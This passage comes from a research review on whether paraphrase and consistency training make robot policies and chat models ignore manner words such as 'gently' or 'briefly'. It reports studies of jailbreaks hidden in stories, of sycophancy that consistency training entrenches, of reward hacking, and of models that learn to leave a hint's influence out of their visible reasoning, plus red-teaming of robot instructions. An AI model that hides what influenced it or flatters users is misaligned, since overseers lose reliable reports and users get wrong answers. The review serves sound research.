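| USB | "gently" | 0.75 | 2.35 | 2.79 |
| USB | "firmly" | 1.98 | 2.72 | 2.45 |
| USB | "rigidly" | 2.42 | 2.53 | 2.26 |
| USB | "harder" | 2.94 | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| Charger | "softly" | 4.68 | 6.61 | 7.37 |
| Charger | "hard" | 9.13 | 5.69 | 6.42 |

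Tactile-VLA applied about five times as much force when told "hard" as when told "softly" on the USB task, and about twice as much on the charger task, where it hadn't been trained on either word. The force it applied also varied in a sensible order across four new words. It had presumably learned from text, before any robot training, that "gently" is similar to "softly" and that "harder" means more force than "hard".

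The π0 models showed no such pattern. In the charger task, both pushed harder when told "softly" than when told "hard". If they trained on the same soft and hard demonstrations, as seems likely, then varied demonstrations were not enough to make them follow these words. The models did not output force, and the arm's path may look almost the same in a soft insertion and a hard one.

Huang and colleagues don't report the spread or number of trials for these forces, so small differences, such as the one between "softly" and "gently", may not be real. Many attempts also failed. Tactile-VLA completed 35 percent of its USB attempts and 90 percent of its charger attempts, while π0 completed 5 percent and 40 percent. Since π0-fast never completed the USB task, its forces there must come from failed attempts. But the large differences in the Tactile-VLA column are hard to explain unless the words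 had an effect.

### Firm and gentle grips in simulation

Recording every task at several levels of force would be slow. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, found a cheaper way to get gentle examples. They replayed existing LIBERO demonstrations in a simulator and changed the stiffness of the gripper. The gripper acts like a spring, so once it holds an object, its force is roughly

F ≈ K_p · δ

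Here *K_p* is the stiffness and *δ* is how much further the gripper would close if the object were not in the way. With a tenth of the stiffness, the same movement gives about a tenth of the force. The researchers kept the replays that still completed the task and added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instruction for a stiff gripper and "gently" or "softly" for a soft one.

The policies were trained on nine tasks in which the robot picks up a grocery item and puts it in a basket. The policies in the first two rows below received touch signals and learned to predict fingertip forces. The policy in the last row did neither, and its recordings stored only whether the gripper should open or close.

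| Training data | Average grip, firm / gentle (N) | Success, firm / gentle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle examples at 25% stiffness | 31.3 / 8.5 | 87 / 79 |
| Gentle examples at 10% stiffness | 32.4 / 3.7 | 86 / 52 |
| Gentle examples at 10% stiffness, no force data | 35.8 / 34.6 | 86 / 87 |

The policy in the middle row cut its grip force by almost 90 percent when told to be gentle. The policy without force data was given the same adverbs and gripped just as hard either way. Its training examples of "gently" came from gentle grips, but the recorded command was "close" whether or not the grip was gentle, so the word made no difference to the training loss. The same thing happens in the grip example, when a rewriter adds "gently" to an ordinary demonstration, except that here the label was true and the recording left out the force that made it true.

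The policy that ignored "gently" also had the higher success rate, 87 percent versus 52 percent, because a very light grip often lets an object slip. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would rank that policy first. *GIFT* (2026), which transfers skills from a sensor glove to a robot hand, reports a similar result. Two policies each picked up and held a cup in 25 of 25 attempts, but the one without force readings squeezed more than twice as hard, at 2.55 N versus 1.20 N.

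Wu and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that touch is essential for gentle handling, but their tests suggest, more specifically, that a policy needs to learn to predict forces. A policy that learned to do this but received no touch signals gripped at 30.4 N for firm instructions and 3.1 N for gentle ones, nearly the same as with touch, although the robot's controller still measured force to reach the predicted target. Policies that received touch signals but did not learn to predict forces gripped at 3 N or less whatever the instruction, and dropped most objects. This is probably because the recordings stored the gripper's width while it held an object, and a gripper that closes to exactly that width barely squeezes. In a follow-up paper, *Tacinf*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also attribute the failure of the policy without force data to the lack of a continuous force to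 predict. They also report measurements from a real arm, on which four policies all gripped harder for "firm" than for "gentle" instructions in three tasks.

### Words missing from the training data

The *Tabero* policy did less well with words it had not trained on. It gripped at 14.5 N for "lightly" and 18.1 N for "forcefully", and completed the task in 61 and 64 percent of attempts, respectively. Wu and colleagues consider these intermediate forces consistent with the words' meanings. The order is right, but the forces differ by only 3.6 N, compared with 28.7 N for the trained words. "Lightly" produced about four times the force of "gently". "Forcefully" produced a force almost exactly midway between those for firm and gentle, as one would expect if the policy could not match the word to either. In two other versions of the model, which received touch data in a different form, the difference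 between "lightly" and "forcefully" was even smaller, at 1.5 and 1.2 N.

Tactile-VLA handled new words much better, though both models build on π0. The studies differ in their robots, tasks and training data, so the reason isn't clear. At least in the *Tabero* setup, the robot's ability to follow "gently" did not reliably carry over to "lightly".

Accurate paraphrases, such as labeling some of the gentle recordings "lightly", could help with this. Wu and colleagues used such paraphrases on a small scale, with four firm and four gentle wordings of each task and the adverb sometimes at the start and sometimes at the end. They paired all four gentle wordings with gentle grips, so this paraphrase augmentation preserved manner, and the resulting policy obeyed the manner words. The experiment had no single-wording control, so it can't show whether the variety helped, but it does show that training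 on several wordings need not stop a robot from obeying "gently".

### Demonstrations that never vary

Most robot datasets are very different. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) examines the text of five datasets that developers use to train or test VLAs. Fewer than 2 percent of the instructions in each were unique. RT-1, one of the most widely used, has more than 3.7 million instructions but only 577 different ones, built from 49 words. The paper lists all 49, and none concerns force, speed or care. The other datasets have larger vocabularies, up to 1,189 words, but the paper does not count how many of those words describe manner.

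They suggest, among other remedies, having a language model paraphrase existing instructions and asking people collecting new data to use more adverbial phrases. Either could backfire if the new adverbs don't match the recorded movements. They did not check instructions against movements in their audit.

Speed has the same problem. *TempoVLA* (2026), which develops a policy with adjustable speed, notes that a trained VLA's speed is "silently inherited from its demonstration data". Researchers appear to have tested robots' obedience to words about speed, caution and care much less than to words about force, so the evidence from grip strength may not apply to "slowly" or "carefully".

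Varied demonstrations are not always enough. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) trained a robot hand on equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-force grips. Policies given the desired force as a number in the text separated the three levels only weakly, while a policy shown it as arrows on an image of the fingertips separated them clearly. All the policies learned from the same 30 or so demonstrations, which may have been too few to connect a number in a sentence with a movement of the fingers. Together with the π0 results on the USB plug, this suggests that a robot needs both varied examples and a practical way to connect words with force.

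A lack of variation in the training data can therefore explain much of how robots respond to manner words, with or without paraphrase training. The *Tabero* policy without force data ignored "gently" even though its paraphrases were accurate, and the published models in Park and colleagues' study ignored directions that their training text had never described. The same explanation may also apply to CoBoVLA, which can't respond to "carefully" in LIBERO-Para's stove instructions.

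This doesn't rule out paraphrase training as a reason models ignore manner constraints. The *Tabero* policy trained with force data follows manner words, so it would be a good starting point for a fair test. No one appears to have retrained such a policy on instructions with the adverbs dropped, swapped or added at random.

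## What is known about chat models?

Chat models obey at least one manner constraint fairly well. When a user asks them to keep as much of the original code as possible, they fix bugs with much smaller edits. There seems to be no published test of whether paraphrase training weakens this obedience. In the closest evidence, training models to disregard misleading hints reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. But hints are about which answer to give, and a model that ignores them may still follow instructions about how to work.

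### Manner in text and code

For a chat model, "briefly" limits the length of an answer and "tentatively" limits how much confidence it expresses. For a software agent, which edits files and runs commands, "change as little as possible" limits the side effects of a repair, and "check before deleting" adds a step before an irreversible action.

Manner constraints on chat models are harder to measure than grip force, which a sensor can measure in newtons for any object. Words are easy to count, but a two-sentence answer may be brief for a question about tax law and long for one about the capital of France. Tentativeness has no unit, so a person or another model has to rate it. Whether an agent asks before deleting is a yes-or-no question, but an agent that asks before every action would also pass. To judge whether an edit was larger than necessary, an experimenter must know the smallest edit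 that would have worked.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, solved this last problem by breaking the code themselves. They took 400 short Python programs that came with tests and put one or two small bugs into each, so the smallest repair was to undo the damage. If *C* is the broken program, *G* the original and *M* the model's repair, their score is

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

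Here *d* is the number of code tokens that must change to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than it had to. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of repairs and judged which repair in each pair was more faithful to the original. The score matched their majority verdict in 96.9 percent of decided cases.

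The researchers gave each model a plain request to fix the function, then the same request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. The added clause lowered the excess in all 50 model configurations, and the average fell by 33 percent, from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort had one of the highest excesses under the plain request, and the clause lowered it from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 already made small edits and barely changed. The improvement persisted when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

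This is the best measurement of a manner constraint in text so far. Like the measurement for "gently", it subtracts the result with the constraint from the result without it. Zhu and colleagues did not compare models with and without paraphrase training, so their figures provide only a baseline for that comparison.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to edit sparingly using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favors those that score well. A repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess editing, and a failed repair scored −0.2. On kinds of bugs not seen in training, the model's excess editing was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a version rewarded only for passing the tests.

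That reward doesn't depend on what the user asked for, so it could teach a model to always make small edits. Adding "change as little as possible" would then have almost no effect, and the subtraction would give a number near zero, even though users who wanted small edits would get them. A fair comparison therefore needs both the size of the edits and the difference the instruction makes.

### Training a model to disregard part of a prompt

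Developers of chat models use consistency training mainly against sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's belief even when it is wrong. A jailbreak is extra text, such as a role-playing scenario, that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures to ignore something irrelevant.

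Each pair of prompts has a clean version and a wrapped version. The clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2?" with two answer options, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user likes the option "5". For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a harmful request, and the wrapped prompt hides it in a story or among harmless requests. The jailbreak data include only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the wrapped one.

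Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has the model answer the clean prompt and then trains it to give that same answer, *y*, to the wrapped one. The loss is

L_BCT = −log p( y | wrapped prompt )

BCT resembles paraphrase augmentation, except that the model itself generates the target. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead penalizes the squared distance between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, counting only the text that both prompts share at the end.

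The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and neither lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. BCT worked much better than ACT against jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But it also made the model refuse more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. The model answered 75.5 percent of these after BCT, compared with 88.3 percent after ACT.

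Irpan and colleagues checked that the models still answered ordinary questions and harmless requests. They did not test prompts in which the added text *should* change the response. In their sycophancy training, the user always preferred a wrong answer. They acknowledge that a model might generalize badly by "ignoring too much information", and that their tests could have missed a loss of attention to detail.

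### Correct hints lose influence too

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the missing check for hints. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four methods: BCT, ACT, a method that matches attention patterns, and one that matches rates of behavior. All four methods used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". The suggestion was wrong for about 80 percent of the questions.

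The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly without help and added a hint that named either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. Afterward, they followed both far less often. Depending on the method, the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

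The losses reward this, since a model can minimize each of them by ignoring the hint. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by giving BCT better targets. When the hint was right and the model's own answer was wrong, they used the right answer as the target, and they discarded other examples with wrong targets. The resulting model was worse at ignoring wrong hints and still no better at telling right hints from wrong ones.

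However, this test is hard because the models couldn't answer the questions correctly on their own, and nothing in "I believe the answer is B" indicates whether the user is right. "Briefly" doesn't pose this problem because it is a request, which can't be true or false. So the result shows that consistency training can suppress useful text along with harmful text when the two look the same, but not that a model trained to ignore hints would also ignore "briefly".

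The models also learned to resist hints mostly where training had always placed them, before the question. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Rate matching on Llama depended much less on position. If learning to ignore a sentence at the start of a prompt barely carries over to the same sentence at the end, it may not carry over to manner words either. But a developer who varies the position in training will get broader invariance, as Gupta and colleagues did with BCT.

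They also examined a few attention heads (components that move information between words) known to carry a hint's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values for the prompt without a hint corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that hints still caused after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. Training had apparently weakened the hint's influence without removing its route to the answer, so "erase" may be too strong a word for chat models as well as for robots.

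As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same answers without any hints in the prompts. This reduced how often Gemma followed wrong hints by about half as much as BCT did, and correct hints by just under half as much, so the hinted prompts may not explain all of BCT's effect on Gemma. Llama followed hints more after the control training. A test of manner words would need the same control, because any further training on a model's own ordinary answers might make it less responsive to "briefly".

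### Copying what a model already does

Consistency training makes behavior uniform, but it has no independent standard for good behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of several faults. One was sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem. They then applied seven consistency methods to see whether the fault grew or shrank.

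ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and BCT raised it by 10.0. The ACT result is solid, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but it fell in 7 of 20 BCT runs, a split that could be due to chance. ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task, by 55.2 points, and BCT reduced it by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable habit that consistency training reinforces, while reward hacking takes many forms and the training disrupts it.

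Africa and Mani's finding seems to contradict that of Irpan and colleagues, but their models behaved differently before consistency training. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that usually gave good answers to the clean prompts, so training spread those answers to other versions of the prompts. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on the clean prompts. Prior training also mattered in a comparison of Llama models, where consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions, which had learned only to continue text, but left it almost unchanged in the versions already trained to follow instructions. The danger is therefore greatest for developers who apply consistency training early.

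None of this work measures manner, but the same logic applies to it. Suppose a coding model rewrites too much by default, and BCT pairs "fix this function" with "fix this function, changing as little as possible". If the target is the model's response to the plain request, the model learns to make its usual large rewrite even when a user asks for a small one. If the target is its response to the longer request, the model learns to make small edits for everyone.

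Other side effects depend on which part of the model the training constrains. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its work. BCT almost eliminated the model's outbursts of apparent frustration, but all three methods that match internal activity made them worse.

### Matching one behavior instead of the whole answer

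BCT trains a model to copy a whole response, including features the developer never meant it to learn. For example, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that after BCT, models that still changed their answer because of a hint were less likely to mention the hint in their reasoning. The clean responses used for training never mentioned a hint, so the models learned to leave it out, which hides its influence from anyone reading the reasoning.

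Their alternative is to match only how often a chosen behavior occurs. The model answers each version of a prompt many times. Let *p* be the share of answers to the hinted prompt that agree with the hint, and *p_ref* the share of answers to the clean prompt that happen to pick the same option. Each answer to the hinted prompt then earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where *T* is 1 if that answer agrees with the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks the hinted option 40 percent of the time with the hint and 5 percent without it. An answer that agrees with the hint earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Training therefore pushes the 40 percent down toward 5, and the reward ignores everything else about the answer.

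Rate matching reduced hint-following on kinds of hints the models had not trained on. The reduction was as large as BCT's for Llama-3.1-8B and larger for GPT-OSS-20B. Neither model became less likely to mention those hints. GPT-OSS-20B did become less likely to mention the kind it had trained on, so rate matching doesn't fully prevent the problem.

The idea could work well for manner constraints. A developer could train an agent to pick the same file to delete under every wording, without rewarding or penalizing how often it asks first. This would avoid training directly against "check before deleting", but it wouldn't teach the agent to obey that instruction. Imran and colleagues also warn that training one behavior may change others closely correlated with it. How selective the method is also depends on which behavior it matches. When Gupta and colleagues used it to match hint-following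 itself, correct hints lost their influence just as they did under the other methods.

### Training on true paraphrases

A paraphrase, unlike a hint, should add nothing to a prompt. Sadrieh compared several ways of training on paraphrases, using four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, 48 training datasets and 11 test datasets of held-out tasks. People wrote the paraphrases, and Sadrieh discarded any that changed an example's task type.

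Mixing all the wordings at random, the simplest method, gave the highest average accuracy on three of the four models. PPCL, the consistency loss described earlier, was the best method for Llama-3.1-8B but did worse than training on a single wording on both Qwen models. CoIN, the contrastive method, never clearly beat random mixing.

Sadrieh also found that training on different wordings of the same examples can push a parameter in opposite directions. In one Llama model, this happened to 57 percent of the parameters. For each parameter, a new method called Prompt-TIES finds the direction with the greater total push and averages only the pushes in that direction. On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation in answer quality between wordings. Sadrieh also inspected six difficult examples by hand. In four of them, the model gave the same answer under every wording, though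 in one of those four the answer was wrong.

That vote is harmless if all the wordings call for the same output, as they did in Sadrieh's training data. Otherwise, it could have the same weakness as the majority answers in *Flip-Flop Consistency*. For example, if one of ten wordings said "briefly" and had a shorter target, the other nine might outvote it.

CoIN pushes some representations apart as well as pulling others together, but it never directly trains a model to separate "summarize this article" from "briefly summarize this article". *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), the original paper on the method, uses negatives (the examples to be pushed apart) that have the same instruction but a different input and output. For a request to summarize an article, the negative would be the same request with another article. The researchers first tried negatives from entirely different tasks,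 but the model separated those too easily to learn much from them.

*RoParQ* measures whether a model is equally accurate on three wordings of a multiple-choice question. Its consistency score is

XParaCon = −log₂( average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings )

so each extra point means that the variation has halved. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier, which was on general-knowledge questions, corresponds to a fall in the standard deviation from about 0.22 to 0.16. To achieve this, the training had the model restate each question, write its own paraphrase and check that it would still choose the same option.

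On math questions, the same model's consistency score rose from 1.924 to 2.316, but its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent.

These experiments show that paraphrase training can make answers more consistent, though sometimes less accurate. They provide little evidence about manner constraints, because a multiple-choice question has the same right option whether the user wants a brief reply or a careful one. None of the three studies seems to test a prompt edit that should change the response.

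### Prompts that differ slightly

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, come closer, because some of their edits change what the user wants. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each prompt they had a language model write nine variants:

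- three that reword the request and keep its constraints
- three that add a compatible constraint as a distraction
- three that change the constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or keep the constraint and change the task

A model passes a set only if it passes all ten versions of the prompt. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts but only 78.4 percent of the sets.

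Much of this drop comes from the strict scoring. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9 percent chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten 66 percent of the time (0.959¹⁰). Its actual score was higher, at 78.4 percent, presumably because its failures clustered on certain tasks. So the drop doesn't by itself show that the variants were harder than the originals.

GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4 percent of cases, and the original and all three versions with changed constraints in 88.7 percent. The gap would probably be larger if GPT-5 often overlooked the changed constraints, at least where following the old constraint would break the new one. Weaker models can be very sensitive to such details. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many test cases fail.

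A word limit is a more precise version of "briefly", so these results are mildly encouraging for manner constraints that a program can check. They don't extend to constraints like "tentatively" or "check before deleting". They also don't isolate the effect of paraphrase training, since the 46 models differ in many other ways.

As with the adverbs in LIBERO-Para, the scoring doesn't check whether a model follows the distracting constraints. One variant adds a request to separate paragraphs with a single blank line, but the program still checks only the original word count, so a model can ignore the new request without lowering its score.

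## How can a harmless rewording be told from a changed constraint?

A rewording is harmless if every way of obeying the original instruction also obeys the new one, and vice versa. "Put the glass on the shelf" is not a paraphrase of "gently put the glass on the shelf", because a robot that sets the glass down with a bump obeys only the shorter instruction. Published paraphrase filters seldom apply this test to manner in both directions. One research team even generated instructions with words like "gently" added and paired them with existing demonstrations.

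### Testing entailment in both directions

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She gently put it down" entails "she put it down". The reverse fails, because she may have put it down roughly. The philosopher Donald Davidson explained this pattern in *The Logical Form of Action Sentences* (1967). On Davidson's analysis, a sentence about an action reports that an event took place, and phrases about how, where or when it happened are further descriptions of that event. "She put the glass down in the kitchen at midnight" becomes

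there is an event *e* such that (*e* is her putting the glass down) and (*e* is in the kitchen) and (*e* is at midnight)

A true sentence stays true when we drop one of its conditions, just as "A and B" entails "A", but it may become false when we add one. The same rule applies to "gently" if we treat it as one more condition, "*e* is gentle".

Davidson hesitated over words like "slowly", because an event is slow only in comparison with something. Crossing the English Channel in fifteen hours is slow for a crossing but fast for a swim. Later linguists extended his analysis to such adverbs, but the need for a comparison still matters for measurement. A grip of 4 N may be gentle for a bottle and rough for a raspberry, so an experimenter should compare a robot told to be gentle with the same robot doing the same task without being told to be gentle.

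Commands are neither true nor false, but a robot can obey or disobey them. Let *S(ℓ)* be the set of movements that would obey instruction *ℓ* in a given scene. Then *ℓ* entails *ℓ′* if every movement in *S(ℓ)* is also in *S(ℓ′)*, and the two are paraphrases if

S(ℓ) = S(ℓ′)

Entailment in one direction is not enough to show that a rewording is harmless. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that, by this kind of logic, "post the letter" entails "post the letter or burn it". Someone who burns the letter obeys the second command but can no longer obey the first.

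The direction in which entailment fails also indicates what damage to expect. If a demonstration satisfies its original instruction, and that instruction entails the new one, the demonstration satisfies the new one too, so pairing them creates no false label. This is why dropping "gently" in the bottle example left the model's response to the word intact. When "gently" is added, the original instruction does not entail the new one, so the recorded movement may not satisfy the new instruction.

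A rewording that adds a constraint can still be used to test whether a robot completes its task. "Carefully turn on the stove" entails "turn on the stove", so a robot that leaves the stove off has disobeyed both. But the same rewording can be unsuitable for training on unchanged demonstrations. A consistency loss treats the two instructions as interchangeable, so each must entail the other.

### Words that are hard to sort

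"Softly" can usually replace "gently" when a robot puts down a glass, because both mean setting it down with little force. But "softly close the door" may be a request for quiet. "Lightly" is a riskier substitute for "gently". Carrying a full glass gently means moving it smoothly, which may take a firm hold, while holding it lightly means using little grip force, so the robot might drop it. We can't determine what such a word means from a robot's behavior. The *Tabero* policy gripped about four times as hard for "lightly" as for "gently", but it had never trained on "lightly".

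In "could you quickly pass me that?", the word "quickly" often means only that the favor is small, but a cook with a burning pan who says the same thing is asking for speed. Neither a person nor a filter can tell which is meant from the sentence and its paraphrase alone. Including a bad paraphrase is worse than leaving out a good one, because it gives the model evidence that "quickly" doesn't matter, while the other mistake loses only one training sentence.

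"Carefully" adds little to some tasks and much to others. There are few careless ways to turn a stove's knob but many careless ways to carry a pan of hot oil. A developer could estimate how much the word adds from ordinary demonstrations, recorded without any request for care:

added constraint = share of ordinary demonstrations that would not count as careful

To use illustrative numbers, if 98 of 100 ordinary stove demonstrations are already careful, labeling them all "carefully" would create only two false examples. If 40 of 100 pan demonstrations are careful, the same relabeling would create 60. Even the stove examples carry some risk, because a model may learn from them that "carefully" changes nothing and then ignore the word in instructions about the pan.

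### Additions that researchers count as paraphrases

Some definitions of paraphrase deliberately allow additions. For *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger asked people to reword reasoning problems in which a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. A rewording could add small details as long as it fitted the situation and left the right answer unchanged. For example, "the man got a discount" could become "the man saved 10% with a coupon", since either would help explain why he is smiling at the checkout.

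That rule suits a problem with two possible answers. If a robot developer uses it with "task completed" as the answer, adding "gently" to an instruction will always be classed as harmless, because it doesn't change what counts as completion.

A similar problem affects work on red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to generate varied instructions that lowered VLAs' average success rate from 93.33 to 5.85 percent.

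The software company Promptfoo describes this result in *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, an entry in its catalog of AI vulnerabilities. Promptfoo classifies added constraints such as "precisely align" as variations that preserve meaning. In one example, the original instruction is to put the black bowl on the plate. The reworded instruction is to align the bowl's center precisely over the plate, "gently lower it into place" and leave every other object on the table undisturbed.

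The longer instruction entails the shorter one, but not the reverse, so the two are not equivalent. The robots' failures are still real, since a robot that doesn't get the bowl onto the plate has disobeyed both. But the difference matters once someone trains a model on these instructions.

Promptfoo recommends adding such instructions to the training data. If the demonstrations stay the same, the effect depends on what the operators happened to do. In most successful recordings they probably left the other objects undisturbed, so that part of the label would usually be true. The bowl will be well centered in only some recordings. An operator who was never asked to be gentle may have lowered the bowl with ordinary force, and the policy would then learn that "gently" means ordinary force. A developer could check all of this in simulation by measuring how far the other objects moved, how far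 the bowl landed from the plate's center and how hard it landed.

Promptfoo also advises having a language model translate "overly constrained" commands into basic actions before the robot receives them. This could well restore task success, but it would do so by deleting the constraints. If a user wanted the bowl lowered gently, either remedy could replace an obvious failure with one harder to notice.

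### A published case of added manner words

In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained robots on the instructions they had generated. Their system, Q-DIG, searches for difficult wordings in eight styles. One style adds adverbs, which they describe as "vague modifiers like 'carefully' or 'gently' that don't add clarity". Another adds unnecessary details about how to carry out the task.

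The paper defines a task by its possible starting states and a goal test, which returns 1 when the robot completes the task. A goal test could in principle include a limit on force, but in LIBERO and SIMPLER, the two simulated benchmarks it uses, success does not depend on whether the robot was gentle. Adding "gently" to an instruction therefore does not change the task under this definition.

Q-DIG scores each instruction by how inconsistent the robot's results are. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, the score is

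J = p(1 − p)

The score, *J*, is highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The researchers chose it to discourage instructions so strange that they no longer describe the task. But an instruction can score well even if the robot ignores its manner word, because *J* depends only on whether the robot completes the task. A language model then classifies each instruction by style, without judging whether its meaning has changed. Forty people also rated how human a sample of the instructions sounded, but these ratings do not show whether the instructions meant the same as the originals.

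For training, Srikanth and colleagues randomly picked eight of ten generated instructions for each task. They then divided the task's 50 demonstrations into nine groups, one with the original instruction and each of the others with a different generated one. An instruction containing "gently" would therefore be paired with five or six ordinary movements, though the random selection may have left some tasks without such an instruction. LIBERO's original instructions never ask for gentleness, so these pairs would closely match the extreme case in the bottle example, where every "gently" came from the rewriter.

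The training raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on new Q-DIG instructions from 63.9 to 88.9 percent. The researchers did not measure force or speed, so the experiment doesn't show how the training affected the robots' response to manner words. It does show that the insertion error can occur in practice.

### What prompts tell the paraphrase writer

A language model writes the paraphrases in most of these projects, so errors are easiest to prevent in its prompt. The prompt from Arora and colleagues protects objects, locations, counts and steps but doesn't mention manner. They used it with two sets of style suggestions, requesting 40 paraphrases of an instruction with each set. One set invited uncommon verbs and "extra harmless context", either of which could change the manner. A verb can carry a manner constraint without an adverb. For example, "place", "drop" and "toss" can all describe getting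 a bowl onto a plate, but each implies a different manner. The researchers later removed duplicates and 74 sentences that appeared in LIBERO-Para, but they don't describe checking whether the remaining sentences kept their meaning.

Li and colleagues published better prompts. They forbid the writer to specify a speed or any other detail that the original leaves open. They also tell a second language model, acting as a judge, to reject any candidate that adds a constraint on "how fast, how gently". These instructions rule out added manner words, which CoBoVLA's prompt leaves to the writer's discretion.

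The prompts guard less explicitly against dropped manner words. The writer's prompt lists what a rewrite must preserve, including objects, colors, materials, spatial relations, containers and goals, but not manner. The judge's general rule is that both instructions must require the robot to do "exactly the same thing". That rule covers a missing "gently", but a language model could overlook the omission because the more specific rules don't cover it. This didn't affect the experiment, because LIBERO's instructions have no manner words to drop. A developer who reuses the prompts on other data could add a rule that rewrites must keep every requirement about force, speed, caution or care, and add none.

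### How many changed tasks get past the filters?

Li and colleagues used two filters. The first was the judge, and the second compared sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, and the second filter discarded any candidate that scored below 0.55 against its original.

The writer produced about 2,000 candidates, ten in each of five styles for 40 tasks. The filters rejected 118 of them, 115 through the judge and only three through the similarity threshold. The judge rejected one candidate for using "drop" where the original called for careful placement. That candidate's similarity to the original was 0.93, while the accepted structural rewrites averaged 0.86, so a threshold high enough to exclude it would also have excluded the average structural rewrite. Embedding similarity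 works badly here because changing one word can change the constraint while leaving most of the sentence intact, and a faithful rewrite may change nearly all the wording.

Tong and colleagues also appear to have relied on similarity. According to a summary on the website Failure First, which has the same title as their paper, they kept an instruction if a model scored its similarity to the original at 0.6 or more. The model learned from the STS Benchmark, in which people rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a 3, which means the sentences are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing. That threshold is too loose to protect manner constraints.

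A stricter check found many more problems in the paraphrases from Li and colleagues. One of the researchers reviewed the 240 paraphrases the team had used in its tests, all of which had passed both filters, and asked whether a robot doing exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. The researcher rejected 78, or 32 percent.

This rejection rate does not measure manner errors. The researcher recorded no reasons for the rejections, and most probably concern something else, since the originals contained no manner words and the prompts barred new ones. For example, one original tells the robot to pick up the bowl and place it on the plate, while its structural rewrite gives the plate as the bowl's "new spot". A robot that slid the bowl onto the plate would follow the rewrite but not the original.

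The figure also depends on the judgment of one researcher, who knew the team's hypotheses but not which style or suite each sentence came from. The researcher may have been too strict. Of the 250 attempts with instructions meant to contain only typing noise, 89 used a sentence the researcher had rejected. But some of those sentences were also reworded, so the writer may have been partly responsible for the rejections.

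Removing the rejected paraphrases hardly changed the team's main results. The drop in OpenVLA's success on the Spatial suite shrank from 38.0 to 35.7 points, and every other recalculated drop also stayed within its original 95 percent interval. On the Goal suite, the rejected paraphrases lowered success by 55.8 points, compared with 31.8 for the accepted ones, which suggests that the labels there reflected real changes of task. Across all suites, however, the labels did not predict how much a paraphrase would lower success. These results also don't rule out a problem with manner, since a paraphrase that wrongly adds "gently" could teach a robot to ignore the word without affecting its success rate.

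The wording of the question may matter as much as the choice of annotator. Kim and colleagues asked the annotators for LIBERO-Para about "the same successful behavior", which invites people to think about the outcome, and the annotators accepted nearly every instruction. Asking whether the robot would do exactly the same thing draws attention to the movement as well. The two teams also judged different sentences, so the question's wording may not explain the whole difference.

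### A procedure for sorting rewordings

A developer can combine these lessons in four steps. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure, so its error rate is unknown.

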